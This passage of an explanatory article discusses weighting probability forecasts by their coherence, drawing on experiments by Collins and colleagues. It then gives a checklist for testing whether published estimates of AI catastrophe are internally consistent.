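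Collins and colleagues reanalyzed this experiment with a different measure of error. After they corrected everyone's answers, weighting then reduced the error by up to 21.4%. Weighting helped more when the related questions were far apart, because the students who stayed consistent were then more often those who knew the answer. Students who saw the questions together could make their answers add up without knowing who first walked on the moon.

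They also applied the method to conditional probabilities, using an experiment in which 2,858 people reasoned about two species of turtle on a fictional island. Weighting reduced the error by up to 38%, but the participants had been given enough information to calculate the correct answers, so the task mostly required consistent reasoning. The method has also worked on real forecasts. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports better accuracy on nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made of events related to the 2008 US presidential election.

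Published estimates of AI catastrophe are a poor fit for this method. Lifland, for example, chose conditional estimates to match a total he already had, which is like seeing the related questions together. People can also easily be coherent by accident. Four participants in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which made them perfectly coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. Someone who says 50% for the headline figure, both conditional estimates and the weight would also pass the check, though they may only mean they have no idea.

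Extreme opinions have a similar advantage if we measure gaps in points. A person who puts the risk at 98% or 99% in every scenario can hardly show a gap of more than a point or two, while someone with moderate and varied estimates has much more room for error. Collins and colleagues found that weighting estimates strongly by coherence favored people who were both coherent and certain. That usually helped on questions of fact, but it did harm when those people were certain of the wrong answer. Coherence on one general knowledge topic also only weakly predicted accuracy on the others.

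### Checking a published estimate

1. Write down each figure with its outcome, end date, scenario and the date the person gave it. Set aside any that answer a different question, such as estimates for an imposed scenario.
2. Make sure that exactly one of the scenarios must come true. If there are gaps, add a scenario for everything else.
3. Replace each figure with a range that allows for rounding. If the person has said how they round, or has given a range, use that.
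4. If there are no weights, check whether the headline range overlaps the span from the lowest possible conditional estimate to the highest. If one figure is missing, solve for it and ask whether the person would accept the answer.
5. If there are weights, calculate the lowest and highest possible weighted sums. If the headline range overlaps them, stop, because the figures are consistent.
6. If it doesn't, state the remaining gap in points. For figures close to 0% or 100%, give it in log-odds as well.
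7. Work out what each figure would have to become to close the gap on its own, and show the person the results. In the slowdown example, they could raise the headline figure to 22.5%, raise the chance of a slowdown to 86%, or lower the risk without one to 15%.
8. If the person can't be asked, report both the headline figure and the weighted sum. Give a reconciled figure only if the gap is small enough to be random error, and say which method produced it.
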